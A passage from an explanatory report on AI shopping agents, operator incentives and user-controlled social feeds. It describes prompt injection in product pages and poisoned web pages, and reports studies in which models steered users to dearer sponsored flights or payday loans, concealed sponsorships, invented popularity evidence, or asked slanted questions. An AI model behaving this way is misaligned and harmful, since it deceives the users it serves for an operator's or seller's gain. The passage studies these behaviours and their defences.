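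In Wang's tests with software tools, presenting facts as fields without sales text reduced position bias and also weakened the effect of praise. In prose listings, uninformative praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A figure the user could verify influenced GPT-5.4-nano's choices no more than one superlative did. When the listings praised the tool with too little capacity, that model chose the capable one 49 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when it saw only fields. A shopping agent could convert every description into the same set of fields, such as material, weight and whether a press is dishwasher-safe. This would also remove the advantage of a cleverly ordered title. But sellers can put false values in the fields, and Wang did not test any way to verify them.

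*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) screens listings for persuasive style instead. A language model scores each listing for appeals to authority, popularity claims, false urgency, attacks on rivals and stories that lead the reader to a verdict, and the system moves high-scoring listings to the bottom. It caught 90 percent of planted arguments and 96 percent of planted testimonials, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. On ordinary web passages, it caught only half of the planted arguments. It also doesn't check whether claims are true, so a plainly worded false claim that a press is dishwasher-safe will pass.

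### Relying on other people's reviews

Independent reviews can reveal a defect the seller leaves out, such as a weak hinge, but an agent that trusts whatever it finds on the web can be misled by pages a dishonest seller has written. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, replaced real products with invented ones in pages that 12 language models used for recommendations. One altered page led models to recommend the invented product up to 27 percent of the time, and altering the top three results raised this to as much as 73.8 percent. The models were more susceptible when they had little information about a product, which is when a user most needs outside advice. Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent the errors, and the models often made up evidence of popularity to support these recommendations.

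Customer reviews on a shop's own site can be padded with general praise. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao and found that only about a fifth of the text in a sample was about any concrete feature. They then took the product that an agent ranked last and added a sentence of general praise to its reviews. The more reviews they padded, the higher the agent ranked the product, even though the praise contained no new information about it.

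Their defence reduces the reviews to a list of distinct claims. It drops comments that make no specific claim, such as "Love it!", and combines forty remarks about a solid hinge into one entry. When the researchers added invented product claims to every review, the last-ranked product rose 40 places with GPT-5.5 and no defence, 32 with an adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method, and 14 with this defence. The reviews came from categories of roughly 50 products each, so 14 places is still a substantial rise.

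The same step also discards the number of complaints about each fault. One complaint about a snapped hinge counts as much as a hundred, so the agent can't tell a rare fault from a common one, and a rival needs only one false complaint to damage a good product. Counting complaints from confirmed buyers separately might recover some of the lost information, though Hou and colleagues didn't try it.

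### Commands planted in a page

Prompt injection means planting commands in a page, rather than trying to persuade the agent that a product is good. Agents in Liu's SovereignPA-Bench succeeded less often when a review contained such a command.

The usual defence is to separate data from instructions. The builder marks everything from a web page as material to evaluate, and the agent takes orders only from its user. Wen and colleagues found that this does little against manipulation that doesn't take the form of instructions. Telling the agent to ignore orders in the text changed the unsuitable product's success by at most 3 points, and for one model the change was an increase. Most of their misleading pages contained no orders. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) identifies the same gap in the leading defences, which are built on the assumption that hostile text is an instruction and therefore miss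 a seller's false statement about a rival's product.

Since no marking is certain to work, a builder should also limit what a successful planted command can do. The model that reads product pages can run without access to the user's address, payment details or full profile, and return only values for a fixed set of fields. Ordinary code can reject anything else, and the agent can ask the user to approve the final product, seller and price. A planted command then could not make the agent spend the user's money, but it could still produce a false "yes" under "dishwasher-safe", so the agent has to check that value like any other claim.

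## Checking whose interests the agent's operator serves

Defences against sellers don't protect an agent's user from the operator, the company that runs the agent. The operator writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation and that users normally can't see. If the system prompt favours certain products, the model receives that as a legitimate instruction.

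An agent with no tie to any one shop can therefore still give biased advice. Suppose one shop sells a garlic press for $20, and another sells the same press for $21 but pays the operator a $1.50 commission. Sending the user to the second shop costs them an extra dollar and earns the operator $1.50. Like a platform's gain, the operator's gain changes the ranking only when it differs between options. But buying nothing is also an option and earns no commission, so even an operator that earns the same from every press has a reason to recommend buying one.

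### How operators earn money

| Kind of agent | Who writes the system prompt | What the operator can gain from a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | The shop | Sales, own-brand margins, advertising fees |
| General chatbot with shopping features, such as ChatGPT | The AI company | Advertising fees, commissions, partner deals |
| Paid independent agent | The company that sells it | Nothing, if subscriptions are its only income |
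| Agent on the user's own device | The user | Nothing, though its tools may carry advertisements |

Amazon's assistant can also buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that this gives shoppers more choice but also gives Amazon data on purchases from its competitors. The brief adds that Amazon doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising deals affect the result. This establishes an incentive to steer shoppers and a lack of disclosure, but not that the assistant actually steers them.

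OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones. In May, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an expansion to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. The same article reports that Anthropic had decided to keep advertising out of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. An audit of ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), found that the advertisements appeared below the answer, separate from its text. This layout helps users recognise an advertisement, but it can't prove that the answer is independent.

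Google began showing advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and had expanded them to eleven more countries by that December. A November 2026 list of advertising networks for agents includes services from Perplexity and from Microsoft for its Copilot assistant, though some networks on the list have closed.

An operator that sells a plan without advertisements may still have other income, such as commissions from shops. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that act for users and could remove the platform as intermediary. Running an agent at home comes closest to this because the user writes its instructions, though a company still trained the model.

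### A chatbot that argues for the sponsor

The best evidence on how far an operator could steer people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored and varied how a search engine or chatbot promoted them.

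Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. The last column shows the average share of each participant's named books that were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no favouritism as zero.

| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
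| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade covertly | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Random choice would have produced about 20 percent, so a high position did little by itself. The gap between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade nearly tripled the rate. The labels may have helped slightly, but the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant.

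The chatbots persuaded largely by underselling the other books. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they added more caveats to the unsponsored books. Short, flat descriptions of those books and added caveats were the habits most closely linked to the choice of a sponsored book. The models' use of these habits wasn't randomized, so the link is a correlation. Still, users who watch only for excessive praise will miss much of the steering. They can also check whether the agent gives each option similar space and criticism.

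Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued a book less when a chatbot had talked them into it. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. In each group, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly, so on this measure persuasion did not reduce the benefit to the user. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. The 1.2-point drop with the search engine was not statistically significant.

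This is weak reassurance. For each query, the chatbot received the five best matches in the catalogue, one of which was chosen at random to be sponsored. The sponsored book therefore suited the reader about as well as the other four, and a reader steered towards it lost little. A real operator would have a reason to push whichever book earned it the most, and its customers would be spending their own money.

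### A hint in the system prompt

The five models in that experiment persuaded about equally well because they were instructed to persuade. Models differ much more when the operator only suggests what it wants. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven conflicts between a user and an advertiser, from recommending the more expensive of two equal products to promoting a harmful service. The paper tests 23 models, mostly as flight-booking assistants whose system prompt encouraged them to favour a few sponsoring airlines without requiring it. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

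In the main test, the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. The table's last column shows how often, when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship.

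| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight (%) | Concealed the sponsorship (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83 | 37 |
| Qwen3 Next | 70 | 69 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 98 |

Claude favoured the sponsor least and disclosed the sponsorship least, while Grok did both the most. A builder who tested only favouritism or only disclosure would misjudge both models. None of the models misstated price, duration or stopovers, so fact-checking would not have exposed the bias.

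The concealment figures are less reliable, because another language model judged the replies. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the experiments on twelve models, gave one set of replies to three judges. Their estimates of the concealment rate ranged from 5 to 34 percent.

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars.

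Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β the weight it gives the user's money and γ the weight it gives the company's. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The repeat study found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent hardly changed its choices, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 points.

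A platform with a small λ does its users little harm, but a model that merely reacts to the hint may sacrifice as much of the user's interests for a 1 percent commission as for a 20 percent one.

An agent's profile of its user can reveal what they can afford, and a biased agent may use that against them. Across all the models, users who seemed well off received the sponsored recommendation 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for poorer users.

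An operator also can't make its agent fair just by asking for fairness in the system prompt. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than before, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma changed the agent's principal, the party it acts for. Shopping agents tend to rate an item lower when it has a "Sponsored" label, and *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this penalty weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform as the principal. So how strongly an agent penalises sponsored items may depend on whom it has been told it works for.

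The harmful-service test is the most worrying. Wu and colleagues had users who needed money ask for help from an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, and GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71 percent of the time. In the repeat study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and ten openly available models did so in 96 percent of trials.

### Asking for a comparison table

In the repeat study, researchers also tried a remedy that any user can apply. They added one short instruction, of at most thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), to the user's side of the flight test. Each model had 100 trials with each instruction. The table shows how often each model recommended the sponsored flight.

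| Added to the user's request | Ten open models (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the last instruction, eleven of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight in at most 1 percent of trials, and the twelfth, a small IBM model, did so in 8 percent. For GPT-4o, an operator's system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero.

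The study's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective instruction also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone produced nearly all of the reduction. Nobody tested a request for a table without the price rule, which might have a much smaller effect.

The set-up does show that a user can override a mild hint when the model can see both options and price decides between them, but it leaves out harder cases. An operator could order the model to sell, as in the book experiment, or withhold the cheap flight, which would then be missing from any table the model made. Many choices also depend on quality, where "the cheapest" is the wrong rule. The researchers did not try their instructions on the payday loans, and they could not test them on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the two models that had become more biased when told to put the customer first.

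Someone using a commercial chatbot loses almost nothing by adding the sentence. A builder should put the user's actual criterion in place of "cheapest".

### Steering through the questions an agent asks

An operator can influence a recommendation before any ranking takes place, by choosing what the agent asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones:

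| | Quality the question omits | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

The agent asks two shoppers, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The first gives 68 percent of the weight to a quality the question omits, 22 percent to comfort and 10 percent to battery life. The second gives 22 percent to the omitted quality, 68 percent to comfort and 10 percent to battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and an honest recommender picks B for both. After a small deduction for price, A is worth 0.76 to the first shopper and B only 0.53, while A is worth 0.53 to the second and B 0.80. The agent has therefore served the first shopper badly, but no one could tell from the conversation which shopper that was.

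Li tested this in September 2026 with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. One model asked a single question. A separate recommender, which never learned who the sponsor was, then chose a product. With neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. The rate stayed at 40 percent when the questioner knew that the platform would benefit from a sale but was told to remain helpful. It rose to 70 percent only when the questioner had explicit orders to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. Those orders made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

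The test therefore shows that the method works, but provides no evidence that models adopt it when given a mild incentive. The shoppers were simulated with formulas, and every case used the same template of two products and three qualities, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in real shops.

An audit that checks only whether recommendations match the shopper's answers can miss slanted questions. A language-model judge checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but it noticed the one-sided question in all 20 when asked about that separately. Asking a second, neutral question whenever the first left real doubt removed almost all of the harm. Users can also protect themselves by stating everything that matters to them before the agent starts asking.

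### Advertisements that arrive through the agent's tools

An agent that runs at home on the user's own instructions still depends on outside services to search shops or compare prices. Many of these services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57 percent. The true share may be higher, since they could not examine services that require a login.

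The problem is small so far, but the advertisements are poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 that the tools returned, 9.3 percent carried an explicit sponsored label. For 42 percent, the tool did not label the advertisement, name the advertiser, explain why it was selected, disclose a commercial relationship or separate it from ordinary results. About 65 percent of the links hid where they led. Most of the advertisements were affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator a commission when someone buys. An affiliate link doesn't always mean a biased result, because an operator can attach one to a product it would have listed anyway.

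An ordinary advertisement blocker wouldn't help much. The best-known blocking list matched only 4.5 percent of the links, because many started on the tool operator's own site or went straight to a shop. A builder can instead look for affiliate codes in the links and compare the results with those of a second tool. At present a model can drop an advertising label when it summarises the results, so the researchers propose that MCP results carry a standard advertising field for each item, which the user's software would display whatever the model wrote.

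### Disclosure, paired tests and open rules

Disclosure is the most widely tried check and the easiest to demand. US guidelines call for endorsers to reveal connections that might affect their credibility, and EU law requires online platforms to label advertisements. But the book experiment suggests that although a label helps people spot the promotion, it does little to counter a chatbot's persuasion once it has started. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure works only for people who have time to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and that users may never see the options their agent rejected. Disclosure is probably more useful earlier, when someone is deciding which agent to use.

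Paired tests, in which the tester changes only the operator's sponsorship, reveal more. Li and colleagues similarly changed only a shop's promotions. Researchers have run paired sponsorship tests in mock shops and with prompts they wrote themselves. No one seems to have tested a commercial assistant with and without its real advertising deals, which only the operator or a regulator could arrange. An ordinary user can ask the same question on a free and a paid plan, or ask two companies' agents. A difference in the answers is only a reason to look closer, because the plans may use different models and the same model can answer differently twice. The test should cover the whole conversation, including the agent's questions.

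An operator could also publish its ranking rules. No one appears to have tested whether this reduces steering, and Li's experiment suggests that publishing the rules alone would not be enough. The recommender in that experiment was fair and had no information about the sponsor, so inspecting its rules would have revealed no bias. In the book experiment, the bias was in how the chatbot described the books. To be useful, disclosure would have to include the system prompt and the instructions for asking questions. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of system prompts, which would let a company keep its prompts secret from competitors.

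### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own gain first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that no such duty currently covers conversational AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions in a system prompt could violate the principle of loyalty if they conflict with the user's instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty without new legislation. The law treats software as an instrument, and a user doesn't control the company behind it the way a client directs an agent.

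They propose that Congress place the duty on the companies that develop and run agents. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect the agent's decisions, and avoid steering users to their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They could use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user consented to more. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

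Such a duty would still allow companies to make money. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) explains that it would stop a developer from trading the user's interests for its own but leave it free to consider commercial factors. A commission could be acceptable if the agent would have recommended the same press without it. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes a weaker requirement, asking policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't. The results with sponsored labels are a reason to prefer requiring agents to work for their users.

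There is no track record in any country by which to judge a duty of this kind for AI agents. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents to benefit their provider to the user's detriment, was still a discussion draft in August 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty first in health care and finance, so it might not cover shopping agents until later. They also expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because each user loses a small amount and can't see it happen. They want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, but an agent that picks a partner's garlic press every time might never cause a serious incident, so a regulator would probably have to run its own paired tests.

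## Re-ranking social media feeds in practice

Researchers have mostly tested shopping agents in mock shops and on archived data, but they have changed the live social media feeds of thousands of people for months at a time. Several tools also let people change their own feeds.

### How an outside tool reaches a feed

A social network's website runs partly in the user's browser, which requests posts from the platform's server and displays them. A browser extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser, can step in between the two. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built one for Facebook, Reddit and X:

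1. When the user opens the page, the extension requests the first batch of posts from the platform, usually about 50.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server.
3. The server uses a model's scores to reorder the posts, remove some or add others.
4. The extension passes the new list to the page, which displays it in the platform's usual design.

Re-ranking has to be fast because the user is waiting. The researchers allowed their server half a second, and fetching the posts brought the total delay to one to two seconds on most platforms. Some of their rankings used a large language model, but it had to rate the posts in advance.

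The extension re-ranked only the first batch of posts, since it could not move a later post up into a list already on the screen. It did not move advertisements, or photos and videos that had no text to score. It also worked only in Chrome on a computer, while most people read social media on their phones, in apps that an extension can't alter.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, is open by design. It separates the servers that store people's posts from the relays that collect them (Balduf, 2024). Anyone can read the public posts, choose some and offer the result as a feed. Users pick these feeds in a tab of the app, according to mackuba.eu's *A complete guide to Bluesky* (2024), and the official apps run on iPhone and Android, so an outside feed works on a phone with nothing extra to install.

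An outside feed on Bluesky can also draw on any public post, so it isn't limited to reordering the posts a platform supplies. But its builder can't change the app around it, so users have to leave the app to adjust their settings. Bluesky also has only about a million daily users, according to Willison (2026), so many of the accounts a user cares about will be on other networks.

### Bonsai: a feed from a written description

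El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe a tool that builds a Bluesky feed from a request such as "I want to see all posts related to US college basketball". It works in four stages, and the user can edit the settings for each:

1. **Planning.** A language model, GPT-4o, turns the request into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit.
2. **Sourcing.** Bonsai collects posts from the chosen accounts, hashtags, searches and other feeds. It starts with up to 100 posts per source from the past four days and looks for new ones every half hour.
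3. **Curating.** GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's list. A post that the user "strongly prefers" gets 8 to 10, one to "show less often" gets 1 or 2, and one to "never show" gets 0 and disappears.
4. **Ranking.** Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, with weights from one of four presets.

Bonsai calculates popularity as likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies. It combines popularity with relevance and recency using a weighted Borda count, which gives a post points for its place on each measure. Suppose there are three posts, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, and relevance counts three times as much as recency. The most relevant post gets 3 × 2 = 6 points even if it is the oldest. The second most relevant gets 3 × 1 + 2 = 5 if it is the newest, so it comes second. Because only places count, a post with a million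 likes gains at most one place's worth of popularity points over the next most popular post.

Ranking by popularity still reintroduces some of the platform's influence, since people can only like posts that some feed has shown them. Users who mind this can choose a preset that gives popularity less weight.

El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai in the summer of 2025 with 15 Bluesky users, who had access to it for a median of 11 days. Together, the participants built 36 feeds and regenerated them 103 times. Twenty of the feeds mixed several topics, and 15 included instructions to filter something out. One participant wanted researchers' posts about their research but not about politics, which users can't get by following or muting accounts.

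Seven annotators each rated 60 posts to check whether the feeds matched the written instructions. They judged 70 percent of the posts relevant and 16 percent irrelevant. Another 7 percent were posts that the instructions should have excluded. These figures don't measure how much the participants themselves liked what they saw.

In interviews about Bonsai, four participants had put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with something close to the first version. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either stopped using it or built another that suited them better. One of them had asked for posts by people living nearby. Bonsai had no location data but tried to suggest something anyway. It would have done better to tell the user which instructions it couldn't follow.

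Some participants enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying that their feed would fill up with similar ones. Others found it hard or uncomfortable to put their wishes into words. One wanted to see less about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it.

The group was small and unusual. All but one of the participants were academics, all already used Bluesky, and each received a $50 gift card. The study had no comparison group. The system is expensive to run because a large model reads every candidate post, and El Malki and colleagues don't expect a big platform to adopt it as it stands.

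### Sliders, filters and chosen values

MySky, another feed for Bluesky, replaces the written description with sliders. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its settings. Users choose how much of the feed comes from each of four sources: accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. MySky then scores each post on how likely the user is to engage with it and how constructive it is. Another panel explains why each post appeared.

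By default, the two scores have equal weight. A user can turn engagement down almost to nothing, which no large platform offers, but MySky's builders decide what counts as constructive. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that angry posts can qualify if they help people relate to each other across a difference. The builders also chose the default, and DiResta and Kramer themselves write of the "tremendous power in default settings". Anyone who never opens the panel gets the builders' idea of a good feed instead of Bluesky's.

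AT Protocol's September 2026 announcement, *MySky*, lists as "coming soon" a language model that will score posts against the user's own written description of what they want to see. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, according to the announcement, because it has to process every post on the network. A simpler feed can cost far less. Willison describes one called For You, which a hobbyist runs from a living-room PC for $30 a month. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and recommends other posts they liked.

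Bouncer works on X and only removes posts. The user types what they don't want to see, such as a topic or a tone like "arrogance", and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a medium-sized open model, checks each post against that description. In *Bouncer*, Philipose (2026) announced the tool for Chrome, Firefox and the iPhone, so X can be filtered on some phones. The model currently runs in the data centre of Bouncer's maker, Imbue, which hopes to move it onto users' own devices.

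With a filter like this, X still chooses every post the user sees, including those that replace the filtered ones. Philipose argues that the filter also "retrains" X, because the user no longer lingers on posts they dislike and X stops offering them. That is plausible, since X learns from behaviour, but Philipose gives no measurements.

Alexandria, which Sato lists alongside Bonsai, offers a library of values and reorders the feed by the ones its user picks. Picking values takes less effort than writing a description, and it may suit people who know what they care about but can't describe a good post. But they have to accept someone else's definition of each value.

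### Facebook's written prompts

On 13 October 2026 Facebook introduced plain-language controls of its own. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026), the prompts apply to short videos as well as the main feed. A user might now type the same sentence to Facebook as to Bonsai.

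Bonsai follows only the user's settings, whereas Facebook decides how much weight to give a request against everything else it wants from the feed, and the user can't see or change that weight. A subheading in Bell's (2026) *Don't like your Facebook feed?* reads "Within reason, of course." Facebook has a reason to keep the weight low, because in Meta's own test people spent less time on videos that matched their declared interests.

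El Malki and colleagues worry that such features could become "user agency theatre", which lets a company point to controls that few people use and that change little. No evidence yet shows whether this is true of Facebook's features. Their advantages are that Facebook can search everything on its own platform, and that nobody has to install an extension or persuade their friends to move to Bluesky. They may be all that someone who wants more gardening videos needs, but a user who wants fewer posts that keep them scrolling is asking Facebook to act against its own interest.

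### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of outside re-ranking ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Stray and colleagues recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and analysed the 9,386 who kept the extension installed for at least a week. They randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to a control group, whose feeds passed through the same server unchanged and so had the same delay.

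The researchers picked two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** does the same but also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that don't fit the usual picture of Democrats or Republicans.
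- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that, in a language model's estimate, both sides would value.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The second of these uses a simple formula:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulative persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several classifiers' scores. Each bridging ranking moved posts in a list of 50 by about 15 places on average.

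The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, the other columns are in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
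|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

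Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. On a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", the gap between feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

The result is statistically fragile. The study had ten primary outcomes, so one could easily pass the 5 percent test by chance, and the thermometer result on its own doesn't pass it. Among people who hadn't used X in the weeks before the experiment, the fall in polarization was about half as large and could be zero. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones, which would have diluted any effect.

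Jonathan Stray leads both MySky and this experiment, and MySky's announcement cites the experiment as proof that bridging feeds reduce polarization. This slightly overstates the result, because the combined effect of the two bridging rankings fell just short of statistical significance. The ranking that also moved toxic posts down did better than the one that didn't, but the difference could be chance.

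People's reported experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been upset by something or seen content that was bad for the world. Two of the rankings, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts the person didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts. The two rankings that only reordered the feed had no significant effect on experience, which is a point in favour of keeping the posts already in people's feeds.

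The rankings had no significant overall effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The averages for time call for more caution than the paper applies. They are almost identical to its averages for the two bridging rankings alone, even though Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. A simple average of the five rows shows a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and a rise of only 0.13 on X. The paper's two sets of averages are probably so close because the statistical model compares people with the same start date, and the control group's dates matched only those of the bridging rankings, which began a month before the others.

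Time on X therefore rose under some rankings and fell under another. Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X in the browser, so an extra half-minute is a large increase. This suggests that a less toxic feed does not necessarily drive users away.

An earlier experiment on X makes the polarization result more believable. Piccardi and colleagues also used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down the feed for ten days. Stray and colleagues report that the gap on the thermometer narrowed by 2.1 degrees, slightly more than in the longer study but well within that study's margin of error. The two experiments differed in ranking and platform as well as length, so comparing them can't show whether the effect fades with time.

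Both experiments show that outsiders can re-rank live feeds without the platform's help, and that doing so changes people slightly. But researchers chose the rankings. Participants had agreed to "small changes" in what they saw, and nobody had asked for more compassion or more news. A feed like this serves the researchers' aims instead of the platform's, and it may be better for society but less pleasant to read. Because the extension left every advertisement in place, the six-month study can't show whether re-ranking weakens a platform's commercial influence.

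### Do people get what they ask for, and do they stay?

The study of Bonsai with 15 users comes closest to testing whether people get the live feed they asked for. No one seems to have run a long controlled experiment in which people wrote their own instructions for a live feed.

There is more evidence on how long people keep such tools, though it is hard to interpret. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 55 percent kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and 5,294 (31 percent) still had it on 10 January. Participants could earn $10 for two surveys and had a chance of winning $500 if they kept the extension for five months, so an unpaid tool might lose people faster. But the extension also slowed their feeds and gave them no control over it, which may have led some to remove it. Stray and colleagues suspect that many left early because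 they were confused about when they would be paid.

MySky's users are unpaid volunteers. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, put their number at over 60,000 a day in August, about 6 percent of Bluesky's daily users by Willison's figure. That is impressive for an outside feed, though people who join an open network probably care more than most about controlling what they see. The daily total also doesn't measure how many users return or how many have ever moved a slider.

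The most popular outside feed lets users leave the platform's ranking without writing any instructions. bskycheck's *Top Bluesky custom feeds this week*, which ranks feeds by the likes they received in the past seven days, lists the living-room feed For You first, with 53,800 likes in total. One of Bonsai's participants wanted more control but admitted, "I also want to continue to be lazy". A builder could satisfy both wishes by starting from what the user likes and letting written instructions override it.

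MySky could test this when it adds written descriptions. It could apply them immediately for a random half of the people who write one and a few weeks later for the rest, then survey both groups on how well their feed matches what they wrote.

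## Access to platforms and the response of platforms and sellers

An agent can help its user only on sites it can access. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge re-ordered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X without those companies' help, but a platform that objects to an agent can try to keep it out. Amazon has been trying to keep agents out since 2025, both through its software and in court.

### Three ways to reach a platform

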